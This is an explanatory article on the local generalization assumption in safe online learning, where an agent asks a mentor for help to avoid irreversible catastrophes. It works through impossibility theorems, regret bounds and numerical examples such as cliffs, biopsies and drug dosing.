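# Local generalization assumptions for acting safely where a mentor never acted

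## What problem does an agent face in a state its mentor never visited?

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes its situation, called a state, and takes an action, which leads to the next state. Many agents learn what to do from a mentor, a supervisor who can show them an action when they ask. No mentor can demonstrate an action in every possible state, so the agent needs some basis for applying what it learned in one state to another. One such basis is local generalization, the mathematical assumption that the mentor's action in a similar state is almost as safe in the current one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) introduced it under that name in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, which studies how an agent can avoid catastrophes, meaning errors that it cannot repair by acting well later.

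For example, *SRT-H* (2025), a paper led by Ji Woong Kim, describes a surgical robot that operated on eight gallbladders outside a living body. None of the eight were in its training data, and it succeeded on all of them without human intervention. The robot had learned the procedure, a sequence of 17 tasks, from captioned videos of surgeons, and it responds to spoken corrections. Observador's *Estudo. Robô realiza a primeira cirurgia realista sem ajuda humana* (2025) likens it to a novice surgeon working with a mentor. According to The Robot Report, the researchers also changed the robot's starting position and added blood-like dyes that altered the look of the tissue. The results are encouraging, but eight is a small sample, and a system that failed on 31% of organs would still succeed on eight in a row about one time in twenty.

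Suppose such a robot, operating on a living patient, finds an artery running across the place where every surgeon in its videos made the cut. None of those surgeons ever operated on such anatomy, so the robot needs some other basis for judging that the usual cut, or any other action, is safe there. Software agents face the same problem in more ordinary settings. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) lists deleting a record, sending a message and committing a financial transaction among the actions whose consequences may persist whatever the agent does next.

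### Why the agent cannot simply try

Most learning algorithms with a proof of good performance try every kind of behaviour often enough to find out what works. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a small example called "Heaven or Hell" to show where this fails. The agent has two actions, neither of which it has tried. One leads to a state with high reward and the other to a state with low reward, and the agent can never leave either state.

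The example is a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting over time. It has states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability for each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so history matters only through the state it has produced.

Suppose the agent picks action 1 with probability p. It has seen nothing that distinguishes the world where action 1 leads to Heaven from the world where action 1 leads to Hell, so p is the same in both. The agent lands in Hell with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, and one of these probabilities is at least one half. If the reward is 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell, the agent's expected loss over T steps is at least (T − 1)/2 in one of the two worlds. A cleverer algorithm does no better, because the agent can only learn which world it is in by taking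 an irreversible action. Adding a third action, "wait", would not help either, because an agent that waits forever never reaches Heaven.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, had made the same point with two environments that differ only in which action leads into a "trap", a state from which the agent can never recover. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that an agent that explores enough to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it loses even the ability to bring about its own destruction. Their proof requires only that the true environment never offers nearly perfect rewards forever.

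Theorists have proved positive results about trial and error, but only by excluding cases like Hell. One option is to reset the agent to its starting point at regular intervals. Another is to assume that every state is reachable from every other, so an agent in Hell could always climb out. A third is to judge the agent only from the state it has ended up in. All actions in Hell are equally bad, so an agent there scores as perfect. These approaches are reasonable for a chess program, which can always start another game, but a surgeon cannot start over with a patient. Kosoy adds that algorithms built for regular resets in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they learn partly through random exploration.

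Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) measured the effect of resets in *REVERSAL-BENCH*. In one simulation, a robot arm learns to move objects on a table, and the experimenters shift the target positions progressively closer to the edge. Among agents that learned without resets, the share of test runs that ended with the object irretrievably lost rose from 10% to 95%. Among agents with resets, it stayed at zero. The experimenters then put a shelf just under the table edge, within the arm's reach. Objects went over the edge as often as before, but no run ended in a permanent loss. Because the experimenters built the traps, the percentages don't show how common traps are elsewhere. The shelf comparison is more informative because the shelf made recovery possible without making the task easier, which separates the effect of irreversibility from that of difficulty.

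The remaining option is for a designer to supply the knowledge in advance, either by listing which actions are catastrophic or by giving the agent one policy (a rule that assigns an action to each state) that is safe everywhere. Some researchers assume that designers can do this, which is a demanding assumption for anatomy that nobody has described. Kosoy argues more generally that human knowledge is often complex, hard to formalise and partly intuitive, which makes it attractive to keep a person available instead.

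### Why a mentor alone is not enough

A mentor immediately resolves the deadlock in Heaven or Hell. When the agent asks, the mentor shows it the action that leads to Heaven, so the agent learns which action is safe without trying either.

If the number of states is finite, asking the mentor for help can work without any notion of similarity between states. The agent asks in each state until it knows enough about that state, and given enough time, it can cover them all. Plaut and colleagues know of two earlier papers, one of them Kosoy's, that used outside help to guarantee high reward in Markov decision processes with irreversible actions. Both assume finitely many states, and in both the upper bound on loss grows in proportion to the number of states.

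Real situations are too varied for an agent to rely only on states it has seen demonstrated. Even a crude description of an operating field, with twenty readings at ten possible levels each, allows 10²⁰ states, and with continuous readings the same state practically never recurs. An agent that copies the mentor only in states it has seen demonstrated would have to ask at every step for as long as it runs, and the mentor might as well do the operation. If the agent stops asking, it is guessing, and the two-action arithmetic applies again in every new state.

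The agent needs a way to decide when to ask the mentor. Plaut and colleagues (2024) note that Bayesian inference is a popular choice. The agent keeps a probability for each hypothesis about the world and updates it based on what it observes. This requires a set of hypotheses that contains the truth, or something close to it, and a feasible way to compute the update. Local generalization instead requires a way to measure the distance between states.

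### The rules of the problem

The two Berkeley papers study nearly the same interaction. A run lasts T steps, and each step goes as follows.

1. The agent observes the current state, s.
2. It decides whether to query the mentor. If it does, it learns the action that the mentor's policy takes in s.
3. It takes an action, a. After a query it can take the mentor's.
4. With probability μ(s, a) the step passes without catastrophe. This number is the payoff, and the agent never observes it.

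The last rule is stricter than most learning theory, which lets the agent see how well it did. It is there because people do not see probabilities of disaster either. A surgeon who makes a cut with a 2% risk of killing the patient usually sees the patient survive, which looks the same as a cut with no risk. Near misses sometimes reveal a little about the risk, but not its exact size. The rule is also useful because it keeps payoffs from influencing what the agent does, so any guarantee holds simultaneously for all payoff functions that satisfy the assumptions.

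The mentor's policy stays fixed throughout the run and need not be the best one possible. Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step *given that none has happened so far*, so the chance of surviving the whole run is the product

μ(s₁, a₁) × μ(s₂, a₂) × … × μ(s_T, a_T).

This is the chain rule of probability, and it does not require the risks at different steps to be independent. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the same product with the mentor's actions in place of the agent's, minus the product above. Both are computed on the states that the agent actually meets. (For Markov decision processes, where a bad action can also lead to worse states, the comparison has to be between two separate runs.)

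The agent has two goals. Its regret should vanish as T grows, meaning it becomes nearly as safe as the mentor. Its rate of queries should also go to zero, so that it gradually learns to work alone. Either goal is trivial without the other, because the agent could meet the first by always asking and the second by never asking.

Low regret relative to a mentor shows only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor's policy is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long run, matching it does not make the agent safe. The 2024 paper acknowledges this and suggests that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no mentor is almost always safe.

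### Why a small average is not good enough

The usual goal in learning theory is sublinear regret, which means that the total loss over a run of T steps may grow with T, but more slowly than T, so the average loss per step goes to zero. This standard is sensible for an agent that recommends films, because a thousand poor recommendations in a million are forgivable.

An agent cannot make up for a catastrophe by performing well in the rest of a run. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent deviates from it √T times in a run of T steps. In one case, each deviation carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, however long the run is. In another, the designer tunes the agent to the run length so that the risk per deviation falls as T^(−3/4), from 1 in 1,000 in the shortest run below to 1 in 1,000,000 in the longest.

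| Steps in the run | Deviations | Average added risk per step, at 1% per deviation | Chance of surviving the run, at 1% per deviation | Chance of surviving the run, with falling risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.004% | 97% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.0001% | practically 0 | 99% |

The agent with the fixed 1% risk is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in any long run, even though it is learning well by the ordinary standard. Its average regret falls tenfold from each row to the next. Safety requires subconstant regret, which means that total regret shrinks to zero as T grows. The second agent achieves this even though it deviates just as often.

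"Subconstant" describes how accumulated risk changes across runs of different planned lengths T, since within a single run it can only go up. An agent that will operate for a hundred million steps has to be more careful at each step than one that will operate for ten thousand, and in the Berkeley papers the designer sets the agent's caution according to T.

### What makes a mentor learnable

How often the agent deviates depends on how hard the mentor's policy is to learn. If that policy could be anything, the agent could learn nothing from a demonstration in one state about what the mentor would do in any other. Plaut and colleagues prove that without any restriction on the policy, an agent that rarely asks for help is nearly guaranteed to cause catastrophe in the worst case, even under local generalization. They therefore assume the agent knows a policy class, which is a set of policies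 that includes the mentor's. The class may be infinite, but it must not be too varied, and there are two standard measures of variety.

For choices between two actions, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a policy class is the size of the largest set of states on which its policies can produce every possible pattern of choices. For example, a threshold policy operates if a measurement exceeds some cut-off and otherwise waits. For any one state, some cut-offs give "operate" and others give "wait". For two states with different measurements, no cut-off gives "operate" at the lower and "wait" at the higher, so the VC dimension of this class is 1.

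The Littlestone dimension is a stricter measure. It is roughly the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when the adversary chooses each state based on earlier rounds and the learner hears the right answer every time. *Online Learning* (2011) points out that this number is infinite for thresholds. The adversary presents a measurement inside the range where the cut-off could still lie, waits for the learner's answer, and declares the other answer correct. The range shrinks each time but always leaves room for another measurement, so some cut-off still fits all the declared answers and the adversary can keep forcing mistakes indefinitely.

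Patients do not arrive in such a malicious order, and σ-smoothness formalizes this. States are σ-smooth if each comes from a distribution that never gives any set of states more than 1/σ times its probability under a fixed baseline distribution. With σ = 0.1, a region with probability 0.001 under the baseline can have probability at most 0.01 at any step. An adversary can still change the distribution from step to step, but it can no longer target an ever narrower gap. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) shows that, under this condition, a finite VC dimension is enough for regret nearly as low as in learning from a fixed batch of data.

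This is still ordinary sublinear regret. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) gives a bound of √(T · d · log(T/σ)), for VC dimension d, on mistakes beyond those of the best policy in the class. For thresholds with σ = 0.1 and a million steps, the bound is about 4,000. Tighter bounds exist when the class contains the mentor's exact policy, as it does here, but the usual ones assume that the learner gets the right answer at every step, and this agent gets it only when it asks. Some mistakes will remain, and the run is safe only if each one carries very little risk. The variety of the policy class does not limit how much harm a single wrong action can do.

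## What exactly does local generalization assume?

Suppose the agent is in state s and does not ask for help. It remembers a query in another state, s', and takes the action that the mentor showed it there. Local generalization limits how much this substitution can change the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe. Write π(s) for the action that the mentor's policy takes in s. Plaut and colleagues assume that some constant L > 0 satisfies

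|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s'))| ≤ L‖s − s'‖

for every pair of states s and s'.

On the left, μ(s, π(s)) is the payoff in the current state s of the action the mentor would take in s, and μ(s, π(s')) is the payoff in s of the action the mentor would take in s'. The vertical bars give the size of the difference. On the right, ‖s − s'‖ is the distance between the states. Each state is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space, and Plaut and colleagues use ordinary straight-line distance, though they note that other metrics would work. L converts distance into probability. If L is 0.2 and the states are 0.04 apart, taking the mentor's action for s' instead of the one for s changes the chance of getting through the step safely by at most 0.008.

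Both payoffs are for the current state s, and only the action comes from s', so the formula does not compare how dangerous the two states are. Suppose two patients have almost identical scans, but one is much frailer. Every cut is riskier on the frail patient, including the one the mentor would make. Local generalization allows this, however similar the scans are, as long as the cut borrowed from the other patient is about as safe on the frail patient as the mentor's own choice for that patient.

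The formula is therefore weaker than its usual summary. In their conference slides, Plaut and colleagues say informally that an action the mentor called safe in one state is probably safe in a similar one. The formula guarantees only that the action is nearly as safe as whatever the mentor would do in the new state. If the mentor's action there fails half the time, the action from the first state may also fail half the time. The two versions agree when the mentor is almost always safe.

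The inequality has to hold in both directions, because the agent could be in either state. A mistake in one direction can do much more harm than a mistake in the other, so L has to be large enough for the worse one. For example, a driver who speeds through a junction because she remembers an empty road may kill someone, while slowing down on the empty road because she remembers the junction does little harm.

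The payoffs may change from one step to the next, provided the same L works at every step. A footnote in the 2024 paper adds that local generalization limits this variation, but it limits only the gaps between the payoffs of different actions. For example, a storm that lowers every action's payoff by the same amount doesn't change those gaps.

### How large L can be

Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the left side of the inequality never exceeds 1. If two states are 1/L or more apart, the inequality always holds and gives the agent no information. For example, if L is 0.02 per metre, the agent can use a demonstration to bound the harm of copying it only at states less than 50 metres away.

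If all states are at least a fixed distance δ apart, the assumption holds with L = 1/δ for any payoffs and any mentor. So for a finite set of states, the assumption is always true for some L, and what matters is how large L is. When states can be arbitrarily close together, there may be no L that works.

The agent in the Berkeley papers does not need to know L, but the upper bound on regret that Plaut and colleagues prove grows in proportion to L.

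### What happens where the mentor changes action

If the mentor takes the same action in s and s', the difference between the two payoffs on the left is zero, so the inequality holds at any distance and for any payoffs. Local generalization therefore only restricts pairs of states in which the mentor acts differently.

Suppose that states are numbers and that the mentor takes action A below some point c and action B above it. Suppose also that the agent is in a state s just below c and borrows B from a state s' just above c. By the formula, the payoffs of A and B in s differ by at most L times the distance from s to s'. Since s' can be arbitrarily close to c, the difference is at most L|s − c|. The same argument works above c. At a distance of 0.01 from c, for example, the payoffs can differ by at most 0.01L. If payoffs change continuously, the two actions must be equally safe at c.

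This gives an equivalent way to state the whole assumption in any number of dimensions. For any state s and any action b that the mentor takes somewhere, the payoff of b in s differs from the payoff of the mentor's own action in s by at most L times the distance from s to the nearest state where the mentor takes b. If there is no nearest such state, the bound uses the infimum of the distances. The assumption does not restrict the payoff of an action that the mentor never takes, but this does no harm to an agent that only copies demonstrated actions.

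In an invented example, each state s lies between 0 and 1. The mentor takes A below 0.5 and B from 0.5 upwards, and is always perfectly safe. The wrong action has payoff 1 − 0.2|s − 0.5|, so it is harmless at the switch and gets slowly worse with distance.

The agent is at 0.53 and remembers that the mentor took A at 0.49. If it takes A, its payoff is 1 − 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.994, which is 0.006 less than the payoff of 1 from B, the mentor's action at 0.53. The states are 0.04 apart and L is 0.2, so the bound on this loss is 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008. The bound is slightly too high because it uses the whole distance between the two states, but only the part on the agent's side of the switch makes A worse.

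If the agent had instead remembered a query at 0.60, it would have taken B, and borrowing the action would have caused no loss, even though 0.60 is farther from 0.53 than 0.49 is. Distance limits how bad a borrowed action can be, but the nearest demonstration is not always the best one to copy.

Plaut and colleagues use payoffs of the same shape in one of their proofs. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections, and in each section one of two actions is perfectly safe. Both actions have payoff 1 at every border between sections. Inside a section, the payoff of the wrong action falls at rate L until the midpoint and then rises again. With L = 1 and ten sections, it falls to 0.95. With a hundred sections, it falls only to 0.995, because the next border is never far away. Under local generalization, confusing two actions therefore cannot be very dangerous in a place where the mentor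 switches between them very often.

### Two mentors on the road to a cliff

The value of L depends on the mentor as well as on the payoffs. In an example with invented but realistic numbers, a car is heading for a cliff at 20 metres per second. The state is the distance to the edge. Once per second, the driver decides whether to drive on or brake. The car needs between 30 and 31 metres to stop, depending on the grip of the tyres, and every distance in that range is equally likely. The catastrophe counts as happening at the step where a decision makes going over the edge unavoidable.

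Braking is always safe at 31 metres or more. Driving on is safe at 51 metres or more, because the car will still have 31 metres left a second later. At 50 metres or less, driving on is fatal. Between 51 and 50 metres, the payoff of driving on drops from 1 to 0, or 0.01 per centimetre.

A cautious mentor starts to brake at 100 metres. Near that point, driving on and braking are both safe. The hardest case for the formula is an agent at 50 metres that drives on because it remembers the mentor doing so just beyond 100 metres. The payoff falls by 1 over 50 metres, so L = 1/50 = 0.02 per metre is enough.

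Another mentor starts to brake at 51 metres, the last point at which braking is certain to be in time. This mentor is also safe, but L has to be 1 per metre, fifty times as large. In general, a mentor who starts to brake at c metres, where c is at least 51, requires L = 1/(c − 50).

Suppose the agent copies an action the mentor took one metre farther back. With the cautious mentor, the agent might be at 99.5 metres and copy the mentor's choice to drive on at 100.5. It loses nothing by driving on, and the formula allows a loss of at most 0.02. If the agent is instead at 50.2 metres and copies the late mentor's choice to drive on at 51.2, it has an 80% chance of going over the cliff.

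If a mentor brakes even later, at 50.5 metres, no L works. There, driving on has payoff 0.5 and braking has payoff 1, and this difference of 0.5 occurs between states that are arbitrarily close together.

The road, the car and the distances are the same for all three mentors. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues accordingly define local generalization as a property of the payoffs and the mentor's policy together. It also depends on how distance is measured, since a representation that placed 50 metres and 51 metres far apart would make L smaller. A designer who can choose between two equally safe mentors has a reason to prefer the one who changes course early, when either action would still be fine.

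### How it relates to Lipschitz continuity

A more familiar assumption is Lipschitz continuity of risk, on which some other methods rely because they measure or estimate risk directly. It requires that, for every action a and every pair of states,

|μ(s, a) − μ(s', a)| ≤ L‖s − s'‖.

Lipschitz continuity limits how fast the risk of each action can change as the state changes, whereas local generalization concerns different actions in the same state. Lipschitz continuity also makes no reference to a mentor, so its limit applies even to actions that no mentor would ever take.

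Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization holds with constant 2L if the payoffs are Lipschitz with constant L and the mentor is optimal, meaning that no action is ever safer than the mentor's. For the proof, let a be the mentor's action in s, b the mentor's action in s', and d the distance between the two states.

1. μ(s, b) ≥ μ(s', b) − Ld, because the payoff of b changes by at most Ld between the states.
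2. μ(s', b) ≥ μ(s', a), because b is the mentor's choice in s' and the mentor is optimal.
3. μ(s', a) ≥ μ(s, a) − Ld, because the payoff of a also changes by at most Ld.

Together these give μ(s, b) ≥ μ(s, a) − 2Ld. Since a is the best action in s, we also have μ(s, b) ≤ μ(s, a), so the two payoffs differ by at most 2Ld.

The factor of 2 appears because the argument uses Lipschitz continuity twice, once for each action. In general it cannot be smaller, because if one action's payoff rises at rate L while the other's falls at rate L, the gap between them grows at rate 2L from the point where they cross. But if the mentor is perfectly safe everywhere, L is enough, because μ(s', b) is then 1 and step 1 alone shows that μ(s, b) is at least 1 − Ld.

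Step 2 of the proof requires an optimal mentor. If the mentor's action is always within some small amount η of the best, step 2 loses η and the final bound becomes 2Ld + η. The η term does not shrink as the states get closer together.

This can happen in the example with states between 0 and 1 if the payoffs stay the same but the mentor switches from A to B at 0.6 instead of 0.5. The mentor is then wrong between 0.5 and 0.6, by at most 0.02. An agent just above 0.6 that copies A from just below 0.6 loses about 0.02, however close together the two states are. Local generalization therefore fails, because no L is large enough to bound the loss at every distance, even though the payoffs are Lipschitz and the mentor is never far from optimal.

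Plaut and colleagues do not require the mentor to be optimal, but local generalization rules out some imperfect mentors. When payoffs are continuous, it excludes a mentor who switches between two actions at a point where one is safer than the other. It allows a mentor who never uses a third action that would have been safer than both. It even allows a mentor who chooses the less safe action on both sides of the switch, taking B below 0.5 and A above, because the two actions are still equally safe at the switch and the gap between them still widens at a rate of 0.2.

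### Why neither assumption implies the other

Without an optimal mentor, payoffs can be Lipschitz while local generalization fails badly. For example, a nurse might disinfect her hands before every procedure in the morning and never in the afternoon. Disinfecting has payoff 1 at any time of day, and skipping it has payoff 0.99. Both payoffs are constant, so they are Lipschitz with any L. But an agent that copies at 11:59 what the nurse did at 12:01 skips disinfecting, which adds a 1% risk of catastrophe. For local generalization to hold across those two minutes, L must be at least 0.005 per minute. Across two seconds, it must be at least 0.3 per minute, and the required L grows without limit as the times get closer. The agent cannot reduce the risk by relying only on very similar states, because the risk is the same at any distance.

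Conversely, local generalization can hold when payoffs jump. The simplest case is a mentor who takes the same action in every state. An agent that borrows the mentor's action from another state then does what the mentor would do, so it is exactly as safe as the mentor. The left side of the formula is always zero, even if the payoff of that action drops from 1 to 0 between neighbouring states.

Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm and the other 3.1 mm, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk instead rises abruptly above 3 mm, they write, local generalization may not hold for a representation that treats size as a single number. They propose a representation that puts the two spots farther apart. But whether the assumption fails also depends on the doctor.

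Suppose a biopsy has payoff 0.99 for spots of every size, while sending the patient home has payoff 0.99 for spots up to 3 mm and 0.70 for larger ones. One doctor orders a biopsy only for spots larger than 3 mm. An agent that sees a 3.01 mm spot and copies what this doctor did at 3 mm sends the patient home, and the payoff falls by 0.29 over a difference of 0.01 mm. The drop is the same however little the spot exceeds 3 mm, so no L works. A second doctor orders a biopsy for every spot of 2 mm or more. To make the same mistake, the agent would have to copy this doctor's decision for a spot more than 1 mm smaller, so L = 0.29 per millimetre is enough.

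The payoff of sending patients home jumps at 3 mm with both doctors, so the payoffs are not Lipschitz in either case. Both doctors are also optimal, so local generalization does not imply Lipschitz continuity even for an optimal mentor. (A sentence in the main text of the 2024 paper states the implication in that direction, but that paper's own proposition and the 2025 paper both state the reverse, that Lipschitz continuity implies local generalization.) The second doctor leaves a margin between the point where she changes her decision and the point where the risk changes. A margin of a tenth of a millimetre would have required L = 2.9 per millimetre, ten times as large.

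The assumptions also differ for risks that the agent cannot influence. If a hidden condition makes every treatment more dangerous by the same amount, the payoffs of all actions drop together and Lipschitz continuity may fail. Local generalization still holds, because the gaps between the payoffs stay the same, but the agent gets no warning from it that the state has become more dangerous. An agent that has to decide whether to operate at all would need that warning, unless the mentor's policy already includes declining to operate on such patients.

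### What the absolute value adds

Because the formula takes an absolute value, the borrowed action may be at most L‖s − s'‖ less safe than the mentor's own action and at most L‖s − s'‖ safer. The second limit is an additional restriction only if the mentor is not optimal, since no action is safer than an optimal mentor's.

It seems odd to forbid the agent from doing much better than its mentor, and the proofs of safety do not need this. In both papers, the central step concerns an agent in state s that takes an action which the mentor took in some state s' at most a distance ε away. Plaut and colleagues reason that

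μ(s, π(s')) ≥ μ(s, π(s)) − L‖s − s'‖ ≥ μ(s, π(s)) − Lε.

This limits the harm from one wrong action to Lε. It uses only the limit on how much less safe the borrowed action may be, since a borrowed action that is safer than the mentor's reduces the agent's regret.

Dropping the other limit would admit some more mentors. Suppose drug A causes a fatal reaction in one in ten patients who weigh less than 60 kg and is harmless to everyone else, while drug B is harmless to everyone. A mentor mistakenly gives A to patients below 60 kg and B to the rest. If an agent treats a 59.9 kg patient as the mentor treated a 60.1 kg patient, it gives B and raises the payoff from 0.9 to 1. The formula with the absolute value fails for every L, because this improvement of 0.1 occurs however close the two weights are. But copying never makes any patient less safe, because heavier patients tolerate both drugs equally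 well.

This example works only because the risk of drug A jumps at exactly the weight where the mentor switches. If payoffs are continuous and one action is safer than the other at a switch, then the mentor takes the safer action on one side of it. An agent on that side loses the full difference in payoff if it copies the mentor's action from the other side, so the one-sided version fails too. For continuous payoffs, removing the absolute value can lower the L that is needed, but the assumption still fails if the mentor switches where one action is safer than the other.

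The absolute value doesn't strengthen the assumption in the 2025 paper's version for transition probabilities, where a payoff can represent the chance that the next state falls in a given set. If borrowing an action can lower the chance of landing in any set by at most some amount, it can also raise that chance by at most the same amount, because landing in a set more often means landing outside it less often.

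## Why is such an assumption needed, and why is it not enough alone?

In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove two impossibility theorems, which together show why an agent needs both local generalization and a restriction on the mentor's policy to learn safely. The first theorem shows that a very simple mentor policy is not enough without local generalization. The second keeps local generalization but allows the mentor any policy, and shows that some mentors are then unlearnable.

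The two proofs use nearly the same setting. Each state is a number drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. There are two actions, 0 and 1, and the mentor is perfectly safe. Neither an adversarial order of states nor bad advice can therefore explain the agent's failure.

### One hidden interval

Suppose the mentor takes action 1 inside one short interval and action 0 everywhere else. Any mismatch is fatal, so the payoff is 1 if the agent's action matches the mentor's and 0 otherwise. The agent knows the mentor's policy has this form but not where the interval lies. The policy class is simple, with a VC dimension of 2, because intervals can produce every pattern of actions on two states, but no interval contains the outer two of three states and leaves out the middle one.

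Local generalization fails here for every L, because the wrong action is fatal right up to the points where the mentor switches.

Plaut and colleagues prove that every algorithm with a sublinear number of queries then has a worst-case regret that tends to 1 as T grows. Since regret here is a difference between two chances of survival, 1 is the largest value it can take. (The result is Theorem E.3 in an early version of the paper and Theorem E.2 in the version published in 2025.)

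The proof divides the states into equal sections and picks one at random as the mentor's interval. The number of sections is roughly the geometric mean of the number of queries and the number of steps. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. With 1,000 queries and a million steps, there are about 31,600 sections. The argument has three parts.

1. The agent probably never asks for help in the hidden section. A query in any other section only rules that section out, so 1,000 queries find the right one with a probability of at most 1,000/31,600, or 3.2%.
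2. The agent almost certainly visits the hidden section. It does so about 32 times on average, and the chance that it never does is around e⁻³².
3. The agent has no good way to act there. If it takes action 0 in every section where it has not asked, its first visit to the hidden section is fatal. If it ever takes action 1 in such a section, it is right only if that section happens to be the hidden one, which has a chance of about 1 in 30,600.

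The probability that the agent causes a catastrophe is therefore about 97%. In longer runs, the ratio of sections to queries keeps growing, and this probability approaches 1.

An agent that always takes action 0 makes about 32 mistakes in the million steps, an error rate of 0.003%, but the first mistake ends the run.

The proof assumes a hard limit on the number of queries, so it doesn't directly cover an agent that asks rarely on average but very often in a few unlucky runs. Plaut and colleagues extend it to such agents by taking any agent whose *expected* number of queries in T steps is at most g and forcing it to stop asking after √(gT) queries, which is still sublinear. By Markov's inequality, the agent reaches that cut-off with a probability of at most √(g/T), so the cut-off adds at most that much to its regret. If the expected number of queries is 1,000 in a million steps, the cut-off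 is about 31,600 queries and the added regret is at most 3.2%.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all intervals at once. It concerns the worst case for each run length, and the hidden interval gets shorter as the run gets longer. An interval with a fixed length of 0.01 is not hard to find, since one state in a hundred falls inside it.

### Many small risks

The other theorem assumes local generalization but doesn't limit the mentor's policy. Its payoffs have the zigzag shape described earlier. In each of f equal sections, the payoff of the wrong action dips from 1 to 1 − L/(2f) and averages 1 − L/(4f). A coin toss for each section decides which action is safe, so a query in one section gives no information about the others.

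These payoffs are also Lipschitz continuous. Replacing local generalization with the more familiar assumption would not save the agent.

In sections where it has never asked, the agent can only guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time. Plaut and colleagues prove that the sum of the payoffs it loses in this way grows at least in proportion to

L √(T / (q + 1)),

where q is the largest expected number of queries that the algorithm makes for any mentor and payoffs. If q is sublinear, this grows without limit. The agent's chance of surviving the run is at most e raised to minus the total loss, because 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ. It therefore tends to zero, although the mentor never causes a catastrophe.

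The coin tosses are only a device for the proof. If the average loss over all possible tosses is large, then at least one fixed arrangement of safe actions produces a loss at least that large. That arrangement stays the same throughout the run, whatever the agent does.

An illustrative calculation shows how the losses build up. Take a million steps, 1,000 queries, 10,000 sections and L = 1.

- At most 1,000 sections contain a query, so at least 9,000 do not. About 900,000 of the steps fall in those sections.
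- The agent guesses wrong in about half of these steps, or 450,000 times.
- A wrong guess lowers the payoff by 1/40,000 on average, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.
- The total loss is 450,000 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ = 11.25, and the chance of survival is about e⁻¹¹·²⁵, or 1 in 77,000.

No single step carries a risk greater than 1 in 20,000. That risk might be acceptable once, but this agent takes comparable risks hundreds of thousands of times.

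The calculation uses averages, and the formal bound is weaker because the published proof counts mistakes only in the middle half of each section and rounds several other quantities in the agent's favour. With the same numbers, the proof shows only that the chance of survival is below about one half. The conclusion for very long runs still holds, because the bound also tends to zero as the run gets longer.

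### Why the number of sections has to be in between

The proof depends on the choice of f. If there are few sections, the agent can ask once in each and make no mistakes. If there are very many, the agent guesses in nearly all of them, but each section is too small for the wrong action to become dangerous. The table shows the same calculation for a million steps, 1,000 queries and L = 1.

| Sections | Wrong guesses | Average loss per wrong guess | Total loss | Chance of survival |
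|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.00025 | 0 | 100% |
| 2,000 | 250,000 | 0.000125 | 31 | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 450,000 | 0.000025 | 11 | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 495,000 | 0.0000025 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 499,500 | 0.00000025 | 0.12 | 88% |

When there are as many sections as steps, the total loss stays near L/8 however long the run is, which is a real loss but not a nearly certain catastrophe. The loss grows without limit only if f grows faster than the number of queries and more slowly than T. Plaut and colleagues again use the geometric mean of the number of queries and T, which meets both conditions whenever the number of queries is sublinear.

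The geometric mean is convenient for the proof, but in the formula behind the table, the total loss is greatest when there are twice as many sections as queries, and it then equals LT/(32q). With L = 1, an agent that asks 10,000 times in a million steps loses about 3.1 in total, so it has about a 4% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Even an agent that asks at one step in ten loses about 0.31 and has a 27% chance of causing a catastrophe. If this rough calculation is right, asking more often reduces the loss only slowly, and the square root in the published bound understates the problem.

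The theorem is also limited, because its arrangement of safe actions again depends on T, with sections that become narrower in longer runs. It does not cover a mentor who changes action at ten fixed points, because an agent can eventually learn those points well. A policy class needs a VC dimension of at least f to produce every possible arrangement of f sections. Since f grows with T, any finite limit on the VC dimension excludes the construction in long runs.

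### Two limits on the total loss

The agent's added chance of catastrophe is at most the number of its mistakes multiplied by the average risk that a mistake adds. Under each theorem, one of these two factors can grow too large. The first two rows below come from the examples above. The third combines the mentor with the hidden interval and the zigzag payoffs, so a mistake inside the interval adds a risk of at most L/2 times the interval's length. All three rows are for a million steps and 1,000 queries.

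| Mentor and payoffs | Mistakes | Average cost of a mistake | Sum of added risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden interval, every mistake fatal | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| 10,000 independent sections, L = 1 | 450,000 | 0.000025 | 11 |
| One hidden interval, L = 1 | 32 | 0.000008 | 0.00025 |

In the third row, the agent still misses the interval and makes all 32 mistakes, but its chance of surviving is about 99.97%, because the simple policy keeps mistakes rare and local generalization limits the harm each one does.

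Mistakes do little harm only if the agent copies demonstrations from nearby states, so it has to ask for help when there is no nearby demonstration. But asking in every slightly unfamiliar state would use too many queries. Plaut and colleagues (2025) describe the main difficulty as balancing how often the agent asks, how often it errs and how large its errors are.

The hidden-interval theorem doesn't show that the missing assumption has to be local generalization. Plaut and colleagues conclude only that "some sort of assumption is necessary", and mention Bayesian inference as a possible alternative. A safe default would also be enough in that example. If action 1 were harmless everywhere, the agent could take it whenever it was unsure.

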